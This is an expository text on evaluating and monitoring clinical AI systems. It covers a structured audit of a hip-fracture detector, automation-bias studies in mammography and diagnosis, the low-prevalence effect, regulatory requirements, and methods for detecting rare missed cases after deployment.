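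A silent trial of a few months is too short to establish a low miss rate for a rare disease. A hospital that sees 100 patients a day would meet only about 18 people a year with a disease that affects 1 in 2,000. The trial can measure how many alarms the system raises and expose large failures on common emergencies, but it can't show how clinicians will respond to the outputs, because clinicians don't see them during the trial.

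### The audit of a hip-fracture detector

A structured audit looks for the worst mistakes a system might make. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, adapted a general method by Raji and colleagues to medicine. It has five steps:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors define what the system is for, how it should improve care and which outcomes are so severe that they should never happen.
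2. **Mapping.** They trace the path of the data and the patient, list what could go wrong at each point and rank the risks.
3. **Collecting materials.** They gather test data, earlier evaluations and a description of the training data, and get access to the model if possible.
4. **Testing.** They look for patterns in the errors, measure performance on subgroups and try to provoke failures by changing the inputs.
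5. **Reflection.** They decide whether to retrain the model, change its threshold, restrict its use, add human oversight or withdraw it, and plan the next audit.

In the second step, auditors rank risks by scoring each one for severity and frequency, and sometimes for how easily staff would detect the failure. In the hip-fracture audit, severity and frequency each ran from 1 to 4. If auditors multiply the two, as is common in engineering, a catastrophic failure that happens at most once in six months scores 4, the same as a trivial one that happens several times a day. Liu and colleagues warn that the score is only for setting priorities and doesn't measure safety. A hospital could review every catastrophic risk first, whatever its score.

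In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (2022), Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues applied the audit to a hip-fracture detector trained on 45,786 X-ray images from Adelaide. On 200 hips with fractures and 200 without, the detector's AUC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. It caught 95.5% of fractures and cleared 99.5% of the other hips, better on both measures than any of the doctors tested. Part of the lead came from the scoring, which counted a radiologist's "likely fracture, needs further imaging" as a missed fracture. When the researchers counted such answers as fractures, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985.

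Further testing found several problems:

- **A second hospital.** On 81 images from Stanford, the AUC was still 0.980, but sensitivity at the chosen threshold fell to 75.0%, so the detector missed 10 of 40 fractures. It still ranked fractures above healthy hips, but many now scored below the threshold of 0.62. Lowering the threshold to 0.0001 restored sensitivity to about 97%, with a specificity of 87.8%.
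- **Abnormal bones.** The detector was wrong on three of six hips with Paget's disease, which distorts bone, or severe deformities. Its overall error rate was 2.5%. These hips made up 1.5% of the test and 30% of the errors.
- **An obvious fracture.** It missed a badly displaced fracture that a person would have found easy to see. The subgroup scores did not reveal this, because the AUC, which ignores the threshold, was 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures.
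- **Subtle fractures.** The detector's AUC was 0.964 on these, compared with 0.982 for the radiologists, although it did better than they did overall. There were only nine.

The drop at Stanford is the best-supported of these failures. With 40 fractures, the 95% interval for a sensitivity of 75% runs from about 59% to 87%, well below the Adelaide figure. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues conclude that the detector would have been clinically unusable there without a new threshold. A short silent trial would have revealed the problem. The result for abnormal bones is much less certain, because three errors in six cases are compatible with a true error rate from 12% to 88%. The researchers treat it as something to investigate further, and Liu and colleagues suggest excluding deformed hips if more cases confirm it.

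The detector also couldn't read hips with metal implants. The researchers excluded more than a quarter of the hips in their collection for this reason (18,981 of 69,344), so the headline score doesn't apply to a large group of patients.

Normand and colleagues reviewed errors in a similar way for a language model that checks patients' medication records. An expert clinician assessed its output for 277 patients from north-west England, chosen to cover a wide range of complexity. The model flagged a problem in every patient who had one, a sensitivity of 100%, but it got all the issues and the proposed remedy right for only 46.9% of patients. Errors in applying knowledge to the patient's circumstances outnumbered factual errors by about six to one. A patient counted towards the 100% even if the model named the wrong problem, so a minimum sensitivity requirement should specify what counts as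 catching a case.

### Whether clinicians catch the system's errors

Hospitals often rely on a clinician to check the output, but experience in mammography suggests this may not be enough. *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2021) reports that American screening programmes widely adopted an earlier generation of detection software in the 1990s and 2000s after promising tests. The software brought no clinical benefit and may have caused harm.

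In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI, then the same 60 with a commercial AI tool six weeks later. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of them. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers found to five or six. Eye-tracking showed that readers also fixated on these images slightly less often with the AI.

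Readers did not simply follow the AI, and dismissed more false alarms when using it: on 14 normal mammograms that it had wrongly flagged, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers advise making it a priority to reduce missed cancers, but without adding prompts, because readers took longer over images with many prompts. All the readers worked without AI first, so the study can't fully separate the effect of AI from that of a second session.

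Two other experiments planted errors in the advice that participants received. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three cases.

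| Readers | Comparison condition | Score in comparison | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening readers (Taib and colleagues) | No AI | 71% | 39% |
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch) | Correct advice | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch) | Correct advice | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| AI-trained physicians, average of six cases | Error-free advice | 84.9% | 73.3% |

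The gap for the AI-trained physicians was 14.0 points after adjustment (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If all the harm came from the three flawed cases, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the model, which means many followed bad advice they were free to ignore.

The 14-point loss is relative to physicians who had error-free AI advice, although KAUST describes it as relative to unassisted physicians. The trial therefore shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, not that physicians would have done better without AI. Of the studies in the table, only the one by Taib and colleagues includes a comparison with unassisted physicians.

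The net effect on readers' sensitivity depends on how often the AI misses a case. Suppose it misses 10% of cancers, and readers' sensitivity on those falls by 32 points, as in the British study. That lowers overall sensitivity by 3.2 points, which a gain of about 3.6 points on the other 90% would offset. For a rare type of cancer that the AI misses 60% of the time, the loss is about 19 points, and readers would need to gain 48 points on the rest to offset it. The same tool could then help most patients but harm those with the rare cancer, and an average over all cancers would show only the benefit.

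Clinicians also dismiss alarms that are worth following up. DOTmed describes a Stockholm screening trial of about 55,000 women in which an AI acted as a third reader. Clinicians recalled 4.6% of the women only the AI had flagged, compared with 14.2% of those only one radiologist had flagged, even though the AI found cancer at a higher rate. A hospital should therefore test its clinicians and the AI together on cases the AI misses and on cases the clinicians would miss without it.

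### Why reviewers miss rare findings

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that radiologists and airport security officers show the same pattern as novices.

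The main cause is a change in how much evidence people require before saying that a target is present. Signal detection theory separates this from their ability to tell targets from other images. If $H$ is the share of targets found, $F$ the share of other images wrongly flagged, and $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

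Here $d'$ measures how well someone can tell targets from other images, and $c$ measures how much evidence they require before flagging an image. Suppose someone finds 93% of targets and wrongly flags 10% of other images. If targets become rare and $c$ rises from about −0.1 to 0.85 while $d'$ stays the same, the person finds 70% of targets and wrongly flags about 1.3% of other images.

A clinician who checks an accurate AI system is in a similar position, because its errors are rare too. Studies with many planted errors may therefore overstate how well clinicians catch errors in routine work. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that a test set with many cancers can make readers more vigilant, so error-correction rates measured on it do not carry over to ordinary screening.

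For high-stakes cases, it is sensible to require clinicians to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output, although this takes more time. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites evidence that clinicians rely more heavily on computer marks when the marks appear from the start than when they appear after a first reading. Test cases with known answers might also help clinicians report rare findings. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which short blocks with many targets, and feedback on each answer, made people more willing to report targets afterwards. Feedback during ordinary work, where targets are rare, can make people less willing to report them, because it keeps confirming that nothing was there.

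### What regulators require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets binding conditions for some types of device. Its classification rules for software that detects or triages findings in medical images require enough test cases to estimate performance, with confidence intervals, in each important subgroup, such as patients with an accompanying disease or images taken in a different way. Federal rules also require manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, goes further on subgroup results and monitoring plans, but FDA guidance is not binding even in final form.

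The European Union's Medical Device Regulation is already binding. It puts diagnostic software in a higher risk class if a wrong decision could cause serious or irreversible harm. Manufacturers must evaluate clinical evidence, monitor devices after sale and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Developers must use sufficiently representative data, report performance for specific groups where appropriate, monitor the system in use, and design it so that the people overseeing it can stay alert to automation bias. These duties do not yet bind medical devices. Under the 2024 text, they will from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028, and in December 2025 it proposed that most of them should not apply directly to medical devices.

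In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Amendments in force since June 2025 require manufacturers to plan their monitoring, look for trends and report serious incidents. The *Good Machine Learning Practice* principles, guidance that the MHRA published with the FDA and Health Canada in 2021, call for representative data, testing under clinically relevant conditions and monitoring after release.

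None of the three sets a general minimum sensitivity for rare, dangerous conditions, or a minimum number of such cases in a test. Permission to sell a system is therefore weak evidence that it handles such cases. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* looked at 36 eye-imaging systems on the market in Europe, Australia and America. Seven had no published peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy, and eight had only one validation study. A hospital that wants results on must-not-miss conditions will usually have to ask for them in its contract.

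### Why monitoring misses rare failures

After release, people usually discover a false alarm when a follow-up test finds nothing. A missed case looks like a correct answer until the patient gets worse or another doctor makes the diagnosis. For a rare disease, that can take years, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. The patient's new doctor may not know that an AI system was involved, so nobody reports an incident.

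User feedback does little to fill the gap. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model inside the patient-record system of an American academic medical centre. Users gave a thumbs up or thumbs down to 1,196 of 74,729 interactions (1.6%). Resident doctors used the system often but rarely rated it, while nurses rated it much more. The ratings also measure whether users liked an answer, and a doctor has no reason to reject a fluent answer that omits a disease the doctor hasn't thought of either.

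Routine records can be just as uninformative. Normand and colleagues hoped to use them to identify which medication reviews had found a problem. But patients' medication changed within three months after 30.8% of reviews coded as finding a problem and 30.2% of those coded as finding none, so the researchers had to ask a clinician to review the cases instead.

Random checks of cleared patients find few missed cases when a disease is rare. If a disease affects 1 person in 2,000 and a system misses it in one of every five patients who have it, the system will miss it in about 1 of every 10,000 patients screened. A review of 1,000 randomly chosen patients whom the system cleared would have only about a 10% chance of including a missed case.

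Starting from confirmed diagnoses and checking what the system recommended is much more efficient. Milch and colleagues used a state cancer registry to find breast cancers diagnosed within a year of screening, including those that screening had missed. Hospitals can do the same with disease registries, death records and later emergency admissions, and pool the results for rare conditions. Each case still needs review because, as *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader* points out, only some of the cancers that appear between screenings may have been present on earlier images. The hospital must also have stored the input, the output, the model version and the clinician's decision.

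Targeted review can find some failures sooner, and it finds more errors for the same effort. A hospital could check every cleared patient who returns within a week, or cases where the clinician and the system disagreed. To get a failure rate for all patients, it would also have to review a random sample of the rest. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting near misses, because another hospital may lack the safeguard that caught the error.

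One proposal is to agree in advance on a "hard stop", a performance level below which staff immediately withdraw the system. With few cases, such a rule often triggers by chance. If a detector truly catches 95.5% of fractures and a hospital sees 20 fractures a month, its measured sensitivity will fall below 90% in about 6% of months, which gives about a 50% chance of at least one false stop in a year. For a rare condition, a better rule is to investigate every confirmed miss immediately and suspend the system for similar patients if the review finds a cause that is likely to recur.
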